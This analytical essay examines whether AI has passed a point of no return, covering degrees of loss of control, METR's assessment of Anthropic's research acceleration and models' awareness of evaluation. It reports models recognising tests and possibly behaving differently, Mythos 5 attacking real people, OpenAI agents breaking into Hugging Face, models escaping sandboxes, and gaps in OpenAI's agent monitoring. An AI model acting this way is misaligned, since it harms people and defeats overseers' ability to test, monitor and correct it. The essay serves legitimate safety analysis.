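A much later candidate for the point of no return is the day AI no longer needs people. Before then, an AI that got rid of humanity would also lose the workers who run its power stations and chip factories. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra says self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within 10 years. The journalist Timothy B. Lee puts the chance below 10 per cent within 20 years, because work in the physical world takes much longer than work on software. People would easily see this threshold approaching, since it would require factories full of robots. But it makes a poor deadline,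 because AI might be able to pay, trick or threaten people into maintaining its machines long before it could do so itself.

### Degrees of loss of control

People can lose some control over an AI system and then get it back. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *The Loss of Control Playbook*, placed 12 scenarios from earlier writing on two scales. Severity measures how many people an event affects and how badly, and persistence measures how hard it is to interrupt the harm. They then distinguished three degrees:

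| Degree | Harm | Can people contain it? |
|---|---|---|
| Deviation | Some harm or inconvenience, too little for US agencies to count as a national-level event | Fairly easily |
| Bounded loss of control | Great damage or suffering | Yes, with difficulty and perhaps at great cost |
| Strict loss of control | The worst possible, such as human extinction | No |

Claude's false tip to the Philadelphia police was a deviation. The boundaries are rough because the researchers used economic damage as a stand-in for both scales. The scheme also omits harm that is permanent but moderate, such as an open-weight model that helps fraudsters for decades, and gradual disempowerment, in which people slowly lose influence without any single disaster. Stix and colleagues left out gradual disempowerment because they considered it too uncertain.

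Experts disagree about how capable an AI system would have to be to cause a loss of control. Some of the definitions Stix and colleagues collected require AI that is more intelligent than people, and others require superintelligence. The computer scientist Stuart Russell requires only a "sufficiently capable machine", which doesn't work as a warning sign because nobody can tell what is sufficient until control has failed. Definitions also differ on whether a loss of control can be reversed. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI allows for people regaining control, whereas the International AI Safety Report describes a situation with no clear way to regain it. Officials could therefore agree on the facts of an incident but disagree about whether it was a loss of control.

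Because the capabilities needed for a loss of control are so uncertain, Stix and colleagues concentrate on where people use AI systems, which resources they connect them to and what permissions they give them. The researchers expect competition to push AI into more and more critical work until society reaches a "state of vulnerability", in which AI systems have, or can get, everything they need to cause a loss of control except a trigger. The trigger could be misalignment or an ordinary malfunction.

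This state could last a long time without anything going wrong. If the trigger had a 10 per cent chance of occurring each year, the chance of five years without it would be 0.9^5, or about 59 per cent. A few years without trouble after AI moves into power grids and armies would therefore be weak evidence that it is safe there. But people in this state can still withdraw permissions and improve their emergency plans, so they have not yet passed a point of no return.

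### A sharp point or a rising price

Kokotajlo allows that influence over AI might decline over several years, and may already have begun to. This decline could be pictured as a rise in the cost of stopping. According to *We need a hardware moratorium now*, a post by an advocate of a halt, stopping the AI race in 2023 would have cost tens of billions of dollars in venture capital. By early 2026, seven technology companies that had invested heavily in AI made up 34 per cent of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The comparison exaggerates the increase, because those companies would keep most of their other business after a halt. But five companies have committed more than $3 trillion to future spending, which suggests that the cost is rising fast.

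Suppose stopping costs c today, the cost grows by a factor of g each year, and V is the most that people are willing to pay. Stopping becomes too expensive after

t = ln(V/c) / ln g

If the cost grows by half each year (g = 1.5) and people would pay up to ten times today's cost, they have 5.7 years. If they would pay only five times as much, they have 4 years, and if they would pay twenty times as much, 7.4. This model still has a last possible date, but the date depends on how much people are willing to pay, which can change suddenly. An accident that doubled that amount would add 1.7 years (ln 2 / ln 1.5).

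If the loss is gradual, the argument no longer implies a deadline. It implies only that a halt next year will require half again as much sacrifice as a halt today, and people have to weigh that increase against what they could learn in a year. This conclusion is weaker but easier to defend, because it doesn't depend on a point of no return that nobody can see. A different danger is that, if no single year of delay looks decisive, people may keep putting off the decision until a halt requires more sacrifice than they will accept.

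Some losses are sudden. A thief can copy a dangerous model's weights in an afternoon, and after that deleting the original no longer eliminates the model. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* on warning shots, the interviewer borrows Hemingway's line that a man went bankrupt "gradually, and then suddenly". Slow changes can determine how much damage a sudden loss does. For example, cutting an escaped system off from the internet is much easier while banks and hospitals can still work offline.

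### Why people might miss the warning or ignore it

Barnett argues that governments may find out where a threshold was only after crossing it. Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, what a model will be able to do once trained, or how to measure whether a model could set off the development of far more dangerous ones. His claim is stronger for capabilities than for chips, because inspectors can calculate how much training a hidden stock of chips would allow and set a limit with a generous margin, though they still have to guess how much training is dangerous.

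People also fail to react to dangers they can see. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made this argument in his 2017 essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*. (Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work.) He begins with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley had students fill in a questionnaire while smoke poured into the room. Of the students who were alone, 75 per cent reported the smoke, compared with 10 per cent of those who sat with two actors pretending not to care.

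Yudkowsky concluded that a fire alarm both informs people of a fire and lets them leave without looking foolish, because everyone knows the others have heard it too. He expected no event to do the same for AGI, because respected experts would keep calling it distant until the end. Even inventors can misjudge their own field. In 1901, two years before the Wright brothers first flew, Wilbur told Orville that powered flight was fifty years away.

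The students in the experiment could all see the smoke, so Yudkowsky's argument is about agreement rather than a lack of evidence. Events since 2017 partly contradict him. More than 1,200 people at AI companies signed the Pacing the Frontier letter on preparing for a pause, although no single event had served as the alarm. But interviews by Field and colleagues suggest that talking about an intelligence explosion could still damage an academic's reputation in 2025. It is also much easier to agree that a pause should be possible than that one should start now. A capability threshold could act as an artificial alarm, because it lets people agree in advance on which test result justifies stopping.

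Many people expect governments to act only after a "warning shot", meaning an incident in which AI does serious but limited damage. Krueger disputed this in 2026, arguing that the usual comparisons with disasters such as Chernobyl and the attacks of 11 September 2001 are misleading because politicians could wait until after those to act. An AI disaster could kill everyone, including the politicians, and might come without a smaller one first. He expects leaders to treat AI like a possible war with a rival power once they understand this. He points out that governments grasped what nuclear weapons could do before anyone had detonated one.

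The nuclear example supports only half of his theory. Governments recognised the danger early, but they responded by building the bomb, and the United States and the Soviet Union went on to make tens of thousands of warheads. Krueger also thinks that job losses, or incidents as mild as the break-in at Hugging Face, could create the political will to stop AI. There is some evidence for this, since two members of Congress proposed their "kill switch" bill within days of OpenAI's disclosure, but passing a bill takes a majority.

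People could also draw the wrong lesson from a warning shot. *Will there be warning shots?*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that a superintelligence would not make a clumsy mistake that gives people time to react, so any warning would come from a much weaker system. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, for example, AI companies might respond that they must hurry to build AI that can defend against pandemics. But a weak system's mistakes can be informative if stronger systems inherit the same faults. The break-in at Hugging Face drew attention to a flaw in OpenAI's training, although the agents were far from superintelligent.

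A warning can come too late even if everyone heeds it. In *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity?*, Krueger describes an exercise in Washington based on *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo helped to write. The AI in the game went rogue so conspicuously that the players agreed to shut it down worldwide and unplug the servers. They lost because this took a few months, longer than they had before the point of no return. Whoever designed and ran the game decided how much the AI could do in those months, so the result illustrates the problem but doesn't show how likely it is.

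### When a model suspects a test

Developers hope that tests will give them earlier and safer warnings than accidents do. But a test is less useful if the model can tell it is being tested. Apollo Research (2026) warns that a model that can deceive people and recognise tests could appear harmless during an evaluation and behave differently once people start using it.

In one test from AISI's work on how well people can monitor AI systems, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96 per cent of runs, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report. The model did not necessarily conclude that it was being tested, or change its behaviour as a result. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some of them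 faster than AISI had expected.

A simple calculation shows how much could be at stake. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that a new model is dangerous. A dangerous model misbehaves in 90 per cent of the tests it takes for real situations, and in none of those it suspects. A safe model never misbehaves. If the model passes one test, the chance that it is dangerous anyway is:

| Share of tests that a dangerous model suspects | Chance that a model which passes is dangerous |
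|---|---|
| 0% | 2.4% |
| 50% | 12% |
| 96% | 19% |
| 100% | 20% |

At 96 per cent, the developer has learned almost nothing from the test. If suspicion arose at random, repeating the test would help, because the model would take about four out of 100 tests for real and the chance of catching it at least once would be 97 per cent (1 − 0.964^100). But suspicion seems to depend partly on the scenario. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that Claude Mythos Preview considered that it might be in a test in about 29 per cent of transcripts from Anthropic's main set of behavioural tests, and more often in scenarios about resisting shutdown or working with great autonomy. If a model recognises every shutdown scenario as a test, the developer learns no more from running a thousand of them than from running one.

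There is less evidence on how suspicion affects behaviour, and the calculation assumes the worst. Anthropic examined activity inside its models for signs that they were treating a situation as a test and that this had influenced a substantive choice. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), Anthropic found strong signs of this in 43 per cent of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. In the post, cheema criticises Anthropic for giving little indication of whether the influence made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

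A small experiment suggests that telling a model it is being tested can greatly reduce its cheating. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put Claude models into an artificial environment that tempts them to cheat, with and without an opening line saying that it was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The line cut Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34 to 7 per cent, but the older Fable 5.1's only from 57 to 53 per cent. Fable 5.2 also cheated very little in most of the other environments built as traps, but it exploited flaws in an ordinary programming task. Developers who relied on such traps could overestimate how honest the model is in real work. peralice calls the findings very tentative because they came from a couple of days' research.

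When a model suspects it is being tested, good behaviour is much less reassuring, but bad behaviour is still good evidence of a problem. After the security incident in July, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in which Mythos 5 had tried to attack real people. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers advise evaluators to take misbehaviour seriously even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

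Apollo Research wants outside evaluators to have access to models' internal activity, so that they can detect when a model suspects it is being tested but does not write this down. Evaluators could also try to suppress that suspicion during a test. Another approach is to rely more on releasing models in stages and monitoring them in use. This avoids the artificial setting of a test, but the warning comes only once the model is already able to do harm.

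### Indicators that could give earlier warning

Some signs of an approaching threshold do not depend on how a model behaves in a test. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose metrics for how much AI research AI is doing and whether people still supervise it properly. One of their main concerns is the oversight gap, the difference between how much oversight the research needs and how much it gets. Unlike the capability–control gap, it can be expressed in a single unit. Suppose 1,000 changes to a company's code need careful review each week and staff review 900, leaving a gap of 100. If AI then triples the number of changes and better tools double the number of reviews, the gap grows to 1,200.

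Companies already publish some of the relevant information, though it is patchy:

| Proposed metric | What it could reveal | What was public by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of AI on research tasks | Whether AI could take over more of the research | Several results, including Anthropic's test of speeding up a training program |
| Staff surveys | How much AI helps in practice | Some estimates by Anthropic's staff |
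| Use of compute | How much research AI is doing | OpenAI's statement that the share running AI coders grew a hundredfold in six months |
| Spending on compute and on people | Whether AI is replacing researchers | Cunningham and colleagues found no company's figure for spending on AI models as researchers |
| Researchers' use of time | Whether people still check the work | Kwa had to assume how much time researchers used to spend coding |
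| Attempts by AI to subvert oversight | Whether control is failing | Anthropic's and OpenAI's accounts of particular incidents |

Public data show more about how much work AI does than about whether people remain in control of it. In March 2026, Chan, Padarath and colleagues found it unclear whether AI was helping safety teams as much as other teams, or how often its errors got past human reviewers. Several metrics together would be more informative than any one alone. For example, it would be a serious warning if a company let AI make more high-stakes decisions while defects in its work were rising. Companies may not want to publish such figures, so the researchers suggest that governments collect some of them in confidence, perhaps as totals for the whole industry.

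Governments can also measure capabilities themselves. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reports that in November 2025 AISI estimated that AI's hacking abilities were doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, and Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded that trend. Suppose the danger began at five times the November level, which is 2.3 doublings away. A government would have had about 19 months from November to act by the first estimate, and about 11 by the second. If it needed a year, it could have waited more than six months under the first estimate, but under the second it would already have been a month late in November.

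## Whether the threshold has already been reached

AISI can measure how fast AI hacking skills are growing by testing models itself. It is much harder for outsiders to measure the pace of research inside a company, and until the autumn of 2026 nearly every figure for it came from the companies. Then Anthropic let METR examine how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's work. The results are directly relevant to whether AI has crossed a speed threshold, but much less relevant to whether people have lost the power to stop it.

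### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff inside Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. A longer list of the data, quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), includes benchmark scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future one. METR did not have unrestricted access to those models or to Anthropic's internal systems, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse data.

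METR published its findings on 5 November. Most of the staff on the project judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models' capabilities on well-specified tasks, meaning those with clear answers, about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025 (Brinsa, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, 2026). AP (2026) left out the restriction to well-specified tasks when it reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier.

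The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast the score rose before and after October 2025. The last column below converts each result into the number of months of progress, at the old pace, that Anthropic made in one year:

| Estimate | Pace compared with before | Old-pace progress in a year |
|---|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times | 24 months |
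| The index, Anthropic's models only | 1.9 times (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8) | 23 months (18 to 34) |
| The index, other ways of analysing it | 1.1 to 2.9 times | 13 to 35 months |
| The index, with all developers' models | 1.4 times | 17 months |

METR added that it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3. Mowshowitz calls that range a confidence interval, but according to Bot Mutiny it is a judgement, and the statistical interval is the narrower one for the index.

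The 1.4 in the last row is the best reason to doubt the headline. METR offered two explanations. Anthropic may have understated its models' earlier scores, which would mean that some of the acceleration never happened. Or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models, in which case those companies' scores are a poor guide to Anthropic's pace. The best models also already get nearly everything right on Anthropic's benchmarks, so the index is becoming less useful for distinguishing strong models.

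Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at public models could interpret the data as a single jump when Mythos appeared, with the trend otherwise unchanged. Unreleased internal models rule out that interpretation, and newer ones raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. An outsider with only public scores could therefore reasonably have concluded that the trend had not changed, as the argument's premise about visibility would predict.

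### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR guessed that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. On that estimate, if the pace has gone from 1 to 2, it would now be 1.2 without AI's help. METR called the figure substantially uncertain and thought other factors had probably contributed to the first part of the speed-up, in late 2025. But it was confident that the cause was not faster growth in training compute.

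Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers get more done has a strong incentive to buy them more compute for experiments, and that counting this extra compute brings AI's share of the acceleration below 50 per cent. The calculation uses Greenblatt's weights of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for research compute. If AI makes researchers four times as productive and the company gives them four times the compute, research goes four times as fast. The productivity gain alone would have made it only 2.1 times as fast (4^0.55).

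The two estimates partly measure different things. If Anthropic bought the compute because AI had made compute more useful, AI is still the reason the company sped up. But the speed-up needs the compute, which matters a great deal to someone who wants to slow the company down. Tadepalli concludes that rules limiting research compute would work better than METR's figure suggests.

METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, so human researchers were still needed for this work even at the doubled pace. Researchers at Anthropic described "signs of life", which suggested that unaided contributions of this kind might come soon.

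### What METR could not publish

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The report states that the company redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress, forecasts, and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic said it wanted to keep out confidential details that could help its competitors speed up.

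The redactions matter most for METR's claims about the future. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but readers cannot see what it examined or check the reasons for the 80 per cent figure. METR conceded that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal, and that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. It could at least disclose that evidence had been redacted and which findings depended on it.

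There are still some reasons to trust the judgement. METR disclosed that one team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and it had a colleague without that conflict review the member's work. Mowshowitz also reports that METR's team had not expected to find substantial acceleration, and that Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. In the same month, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) drew on METR's tests of public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. They likewise found that the skills AI research needs were improving fast, and that these skills were becoming harder to measure.

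METR depends on companies for access, and acknowledged that it could lose some of that access by criticising the redactions. Mowshowitz wants Congress to see the unredacted version, and supports a proposal by the journalist Kelsey Piper to subpoena it.

### Anthropic's threshold

A doubled pace happens to be where Anthropic drew a line. Its Responsible Scaling Policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". As Cotra explains, under the version in force since July 2026 the company meets the threshold when two things are true:

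1. It observes or expects overall capabilities to progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to AI research.
2. This is plausibly attributable to AI automating the research, rather than to faster growth in compute or other inputs.

METR's measure differs from the policy's in two ways. It covered well-specified tasks rather than overall capabilities, and it compared the present pace with the average over 19 months rather than the fastest sustained pace. If the fastest sustained pace was 1.2 times the average, an estimate of 1.9 by METR's method would be about 1.6 by Anthropic's. If AI was already speeding up research during those 19 months, the estimate would need an upward correction.

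In February, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research as very low, relying partly on a survey of its staff. METR objected that the survey had a small sample and coarse questions, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a no. Anthropic also overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially well before it could do all of it. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

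In its next risk report, published on 14 August, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably but did not think the pace had doubled, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). It still rated the risk from automated research as low, but was less confident than before because the models had saturated its best tests, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

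The private version of the report, which METR read, was less definite. Brinsa reports that its central estimate was just below two, and that Anthropic thought this more likely to be too high than too low. But the company added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". From one of its leading indicators, METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97. Over a year, the difference between 1.97 and 2 is about eleven days of progress at the old pace. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to the public than "less than two".

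METR reviewed the August report separately in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

Anthropic's position changed within days. In early November it told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 6 November Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, wrote that the company appeared to have already crossed it. On 10 November Anthropic amended its securities filing to say that it had met the threshold. It said it based this "on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models.

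The disagreement with Cotra is smaller than it looks, because the policy counts expected as well as observed acceleration. Both sides accept that Anthropic has met the threshold, and they differ only over whether its present models have already done so. The episode shows how much discretion a company has when it measures its own progress against a threshold it set. The evidence puts the acceleration so close to two that choices about baselines and averages can decide the answer.

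Anthropic's threshold is an early warning. Neither of its conditions concerns whether people can still stop or correct AI, so a company could meet both while keeping every model under firm control. It could also drop back below the threshold if its progress slowed. In August, when Anthropic was close to the threshold or past it, OpenAI paused its largest training run, so at least one company could still halt a major project while the industry was progressing quickly.

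### Faster progress and an intelligence explosion

Many readers took METR's findings as a sign that recursive self-improvement was close. Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI, projected from the trend in Anthropic's internal data that Claude would be leading the company's research by mid-2027 and might do nearly all of it by the end of that year. Mowshowitz estimates that, by naive extrapolation, full recursive self-improvement is less than a year away.

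Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, separates two conclusions. He now thinks it much more likely that AI will soon automate AI research completely, because it is both better at the work and improving faster than he had realised. He is only moderately more confident that progress would then keep accelerating without more chips. That depends on a chain with three links:

| Link | What Davidson concludes from METR's findings |
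|---|---|
| Better models supply more research labour | Much stronger than he thought |
| More labour produces more research, even if compute stays fixed | Stronger than he thought, but compute could still become a bottleneck |
| More research produces better models | Slightly stronger than he thought |

On the middle link, he argues that research sped up even though compute growth did not. If research could go no faster than its compute allowed, extra labour would have made little difference. This rules out the strictest version of the bottleneck objection, which Davidson says some economists have endorsed. But if Tadepalli is right that compute for experiments grew along with labour, the middle link has not been tested much. Anthropic's figures for research compute would do much to settle this.

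Davidson adds that automating AI research would make progress two to three times faster even without an explosion, and he doesn't think society could handle that. So sceptics could be right that there will be no explosion, and institutions might still fail to keep up.

### Whether anything irreversible has happened

AI has already passed some irreversible points. Nobody can withdraw the open-weight models that turn security fixes into working attacks, or erase what researchers know about the training methods of the past three years. Barnett lists both released weights and better algorithms among the changes that are almost impossible to reverse. It is still defensible to say that none of these changes has yet taken away the ability to prevent much worse ones.

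The rest of Barnett's list supports that claim. The developments he fears most are a catastrophically dangerous model, the release of its weights, and a model that can survive without its developers. OpenAI has built a model that meets the company's Critical threshold for hacking, which is uncomfortably close to the first. But the company holds the weights and can withdraw the model. There is no public evidence of a model surviving on its own. Most AI chips are still in large data centres, and governments can still order a halt, though none has.

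The public record could look just as it does now even if weights had been stolen or a hidden copy of a model existed. Hugging Face announced its break-in without knowing that OpenAI's agents were responsible, and Anthropic took about seven months to discover one of its own. Because discovery can take months, a clean record in December is much better evidence that nothing happened in September than that nothing happened in November.

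Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, then computer scientists at Princeton, made the fullest case against the runaway train argument in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They treat inventing AI methods, building useful products and adopting those products as separate steps. Adoption is slow because people have to change how they work. Factories took decades to gain much from electric motors, for example, because owners had to redesign the buildings and reorganise the work around them. In areas where mistakes can kill, such as medicine, safety rules slow adoption further.

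The essay also distinguishes capability from power. A system may be very good at planning and still be able to do little if the people who run it restrict its access, audit its work and install circuit breakers that cut it off. On this view, a capable AI becomes dangerous only if people give it power, and they have many ordinary ways to avoid doing so.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Narayanan and Rishi Bommasani now call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. They take seriously the prospect that AI will automate AI research, but don't assume that this will lead to superintelligence. They think human and organisational change will determine how quickly AI has its effects, and they see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with verifiable results and on open-ended tasks.

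METR's findings fit well with the idea of a chasm between AI's progress on tasks with checkable answers and its progress on other tasks. METR measured only well-specified tasks and said it was uncertain how the results relate to broader real-world ability. It also found that the most important parts of model training still needed people. A critic of the runaway train argument could accept every number in the assessment and still argue that AI is advancing rapidly only where answers can be checked.

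The reply is weaker than it sounds, because much of AI research consists of tasks with results that someone can check, such as making a training run faster. If improving narrow skills is enough to speed up the development of better models, the chasm may limit what AI can do for a hospital without limiting the pace of AI research much. The "signs of life" in METR's interviews also suggest that the chasm may be closing in at least one open-ended field.

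The claim about institutions is strongest for AI's effects on the economy and weakest inside AI companies, which adopt their own products almost at once. Claude went from writing a few per cent of Anthropic's code to writing most of it in little more than a year, with no regulator to satisfy and hardly any customers to persuade. Caution about AI at a bank does not slow its adoption inside an AI company. Slow institutions also have a drawback, since legislatures and treaty negotiators are institutions too. If people take ten years to reorganise their work around AI, they may take about as long to build the means of controlling it. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan seem to recognise this, since they urge institutional reform and call society's resilience the most neglected defence.

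Events in 2026 did more to weaken the distinction between capability and power. OpenAI's agents gained administrator access to a research cluster that nobody had meant to give them, and in tests Mythos 5 often used files and credentials from outside its sandbox. A system good enough at hacking can take some of the power its operators withhold. Mythos 5.2 stayed within its sandbox far more often. This is evidence that developers can restore the distinction, at least in tests, but they now have to work to maintain it.

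### "Not yet" and "never"

People who say that AI has not passed a threshold often mean one of two things. Some think there is a point of no return ahead. They can agree with Krueger about everything except the date, and a finding that progress has doubled should worry them because it brings that point nearer. Others think there is no such point, however fast progress becomes.

Kapoor and Narayanan defended a version of the second view in their 2025 essay *AGI is not a milestone*, arguing that no level of capability will by itself lead to sudden effects. AI spreads gradually through products and organisations, unlike nuclear weapons, which had an unmistakable first test, and people may not agree even in hindsight on when general intelligence arrived.

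The evidence since then mostly supports them. OpenAI declared on 1 September that Astra had reached its Critical threshold and began releasing it within days, and no disaster followed. Anthropic's research sped up gradually over about a year. If progress stays this continuous, searching for the exact moment when AI becomes unstoppable is probably a waste of effort.

But AI can pass a point of no return when a company publishes a model's weights or when stopping becomes too expensive, not only when it reaches a certain level of capability. Even if Kapoor and Narayanan's thesis about capabilities is entirely right, the runaway train argument could still hold because of how AI spreads or how much people come to depend on it.

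A sceptic who denies that there is any point of no return would have to argue that people will always be able to regain control without losses they would find unacceptable. That is much harder to defend for a technology made of files that fit on a pocket-sized drive. It may be true of AI today, but that would only show that the point has not yet been reached, and it needs checking again with each new model.

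### Objections that later results have overtaken

Some well-known objections concerned the speed of progress rather than the possibility of control, and several of them have aged badly.

In August 2025, just after GPT-5 came out and disappointed many users, the computer scientist Cal Newport published an essay in The New Yorker called *What If A.I. Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?* He argued that larger training runs no longer improved models as much as they once had, and that companies had turned to refining finished models instead, which he expected to bring smaller gains. His view was reasonable at the time. The period of doubled progress that METR measured began two months later. Newport was right that companies were relying more on work done after the main training run, but he underestimated how much that work would improve the models.

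Another objection, based largely on METR's early 2025 trial, was that AI did not even help programmers. In that trial, AI slowed experienced programmers down. The result was good evidence about the tools of the time, but it has little bearing on 2026, when METR concluded that AI was responsible for most of a doubling in the pace of research.

The objection that AI companies exaggerate has a little more support. In October 2026 Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters, who have an unusually good record of predicting events, were furthest off, along with the general public. AI experts did better but still expected too little. Company leaders did exaggerate slightly, but their forecasts were closer than the superforecasters'.

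Todd said that he, too, had underestimated progress. He was more bullish than most, but had predicted that the best models would solve 32 per cent of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. They had reached 94 per cent by September.

The scoring is a good reason to doubt that dangerous capabilities must be decades away. It is not evidence that people are losing control, since revenue and benchmark scores do not measure control. The errors may also not carry over to the next period, because forecasters who have just learned that they were too cautious may overcorrect.

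Benchmarks don't show whether AI is producing more new and useful results, and one way to find out is to count discoveries. Discoveries measure real achievement better than test scores do, and are much harder for a developer to train towards. According to METR's *Notes*, in August 2026 Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush used public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms to examine whether language models had raised the rate of discovery.

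Public discoveries are also a slow and insensitive measure. Suppose AI contributes to 10 per cent of the discoveries in a field, and its contribution then triples. The total rises by only 20 per cent, which may be hard to distinguish from an ordinary good year. Researchers need time to check and publish results, and AI companies keep many of their best training methods secret. A sharp rise in public discoveries would be strong evidence of acceleration, but the lack of a rise in August could not rule out the speed-up that METR found inside Anthropic three months later.

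### Claims that control is already slipping

Some people think AI progress has already passed the threshold. In June 2025 OpenAI's Sam Altman opened his essay *The Gentle Singularity* with the words "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." An event horizon is the boundary around a black hole from which nothing can return. Altman's claim looks more plausible now as a description of speed, but the implication that progress is beyond control conflicts with what OpenAI has done since. In August 2026 the company suspended its largest training run, and in November Altman proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. Neither step would make sense if progress could no longer be controlled.

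The computer scientist Stuart Russell argued in *Human Compatible* (2019) that fairly simple systems had already begun to change people without anyone intending it. Social media companies designed their algorithms to maximise clicks. An algorithm can get more clicks by showing people what they like, but also by changing people so that their preferences are easier to predict. Russell argued that the algorithms had learned to change people in this way, partly by pushing users towards more extreme views.

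The example fits the runaway train argument because nobody noticed the problem until billions of people were using the systems. It is weaker as evidence that the systems cannot be stopped. A company can replace its algorithm overnight, and the European Union now requires the largest platforms to offer users a feed that does not rely on profiling them. Companies avoid larger changes mostly because the present design makes money. Researchers also disagree about how much the algorithms, rather than users' own choices, are responsible for extreme views. Russell's example is best read as an early case of dependence and commercial interest making a technology hard to correct.

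Krueger goes further in *Rogue AI is already here*. He is right if "rogue" means that a system acts against the instructions of the people in charge of it, which AI agents did repeatedly in 2026. The word also suggests a system that no one can stop, but companies and testers ended all of the known incidents, although sometimes weeks or months late.

A more careful version of the claim is that control has weakened without having failed. Several findings support it:

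- Between February and August 2026, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", as ai.rud.is reports.
- METR and the safety group Redwood Research spent three weeks probing the system that OpenAI used to monitor its internal agents until 21 July, and found vulnerabilities in it. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI says it has patched those that affected the system in use, which METR has not verified.
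- In November, Uzay Girit, Kaivu Hariharan and Leni Shor used AI agents to explore 19 tests of alignment and 36 tests of capability. METR reports that recent models are increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because an environment looks fake or a task looks like a trap.

Models can recognise alignment tests, which makes other test results harder to trust, including the reassuring ones. The weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring are less alarming in one respect, because outsiders who looked for them found them and the company could repair them. But they existed when the company needed the monitoring, during the weeks when its agents were breaking into Hugging Face.

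These findings mostly concern people's ability to notice a problem. They reveal much less about whether anyone could stop a system after noticing one, and the 2026 record on stopping systems is fairly good. People who believe control is slipping can point out that being able to shut a system down doesn't help if no one knows when to do it. Those who disagree can answer that companies are still finding and fixing the faults, and that METR, after seeing Anthropic's private data, agreed that the risk from Anthropic's July models was low.

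The most useful figure would be the share of the extra research effort that goes into control. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its compute between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped the check midway through the assessment, before METR had reached any conclusion.

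## Acting now or waiting for clearer evidence

Many people want governments to act on AI before anyone can measure how well humans are keeping control of it. They often call the present an inflection point, meaning that changing course will be much harder afterward. In mathematics, an inflection point is where a curve starts to bend the other way, and steady exponential growth never has one. An exponential curve seems about to take off whichever year one looks at it from, so fast progress alone does not make 2026 special. A change in the pace of progress, like the one METR found at Anthropic, might make it special, and so might losing a way to stop that progress.

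### What people ask for when they say time is short

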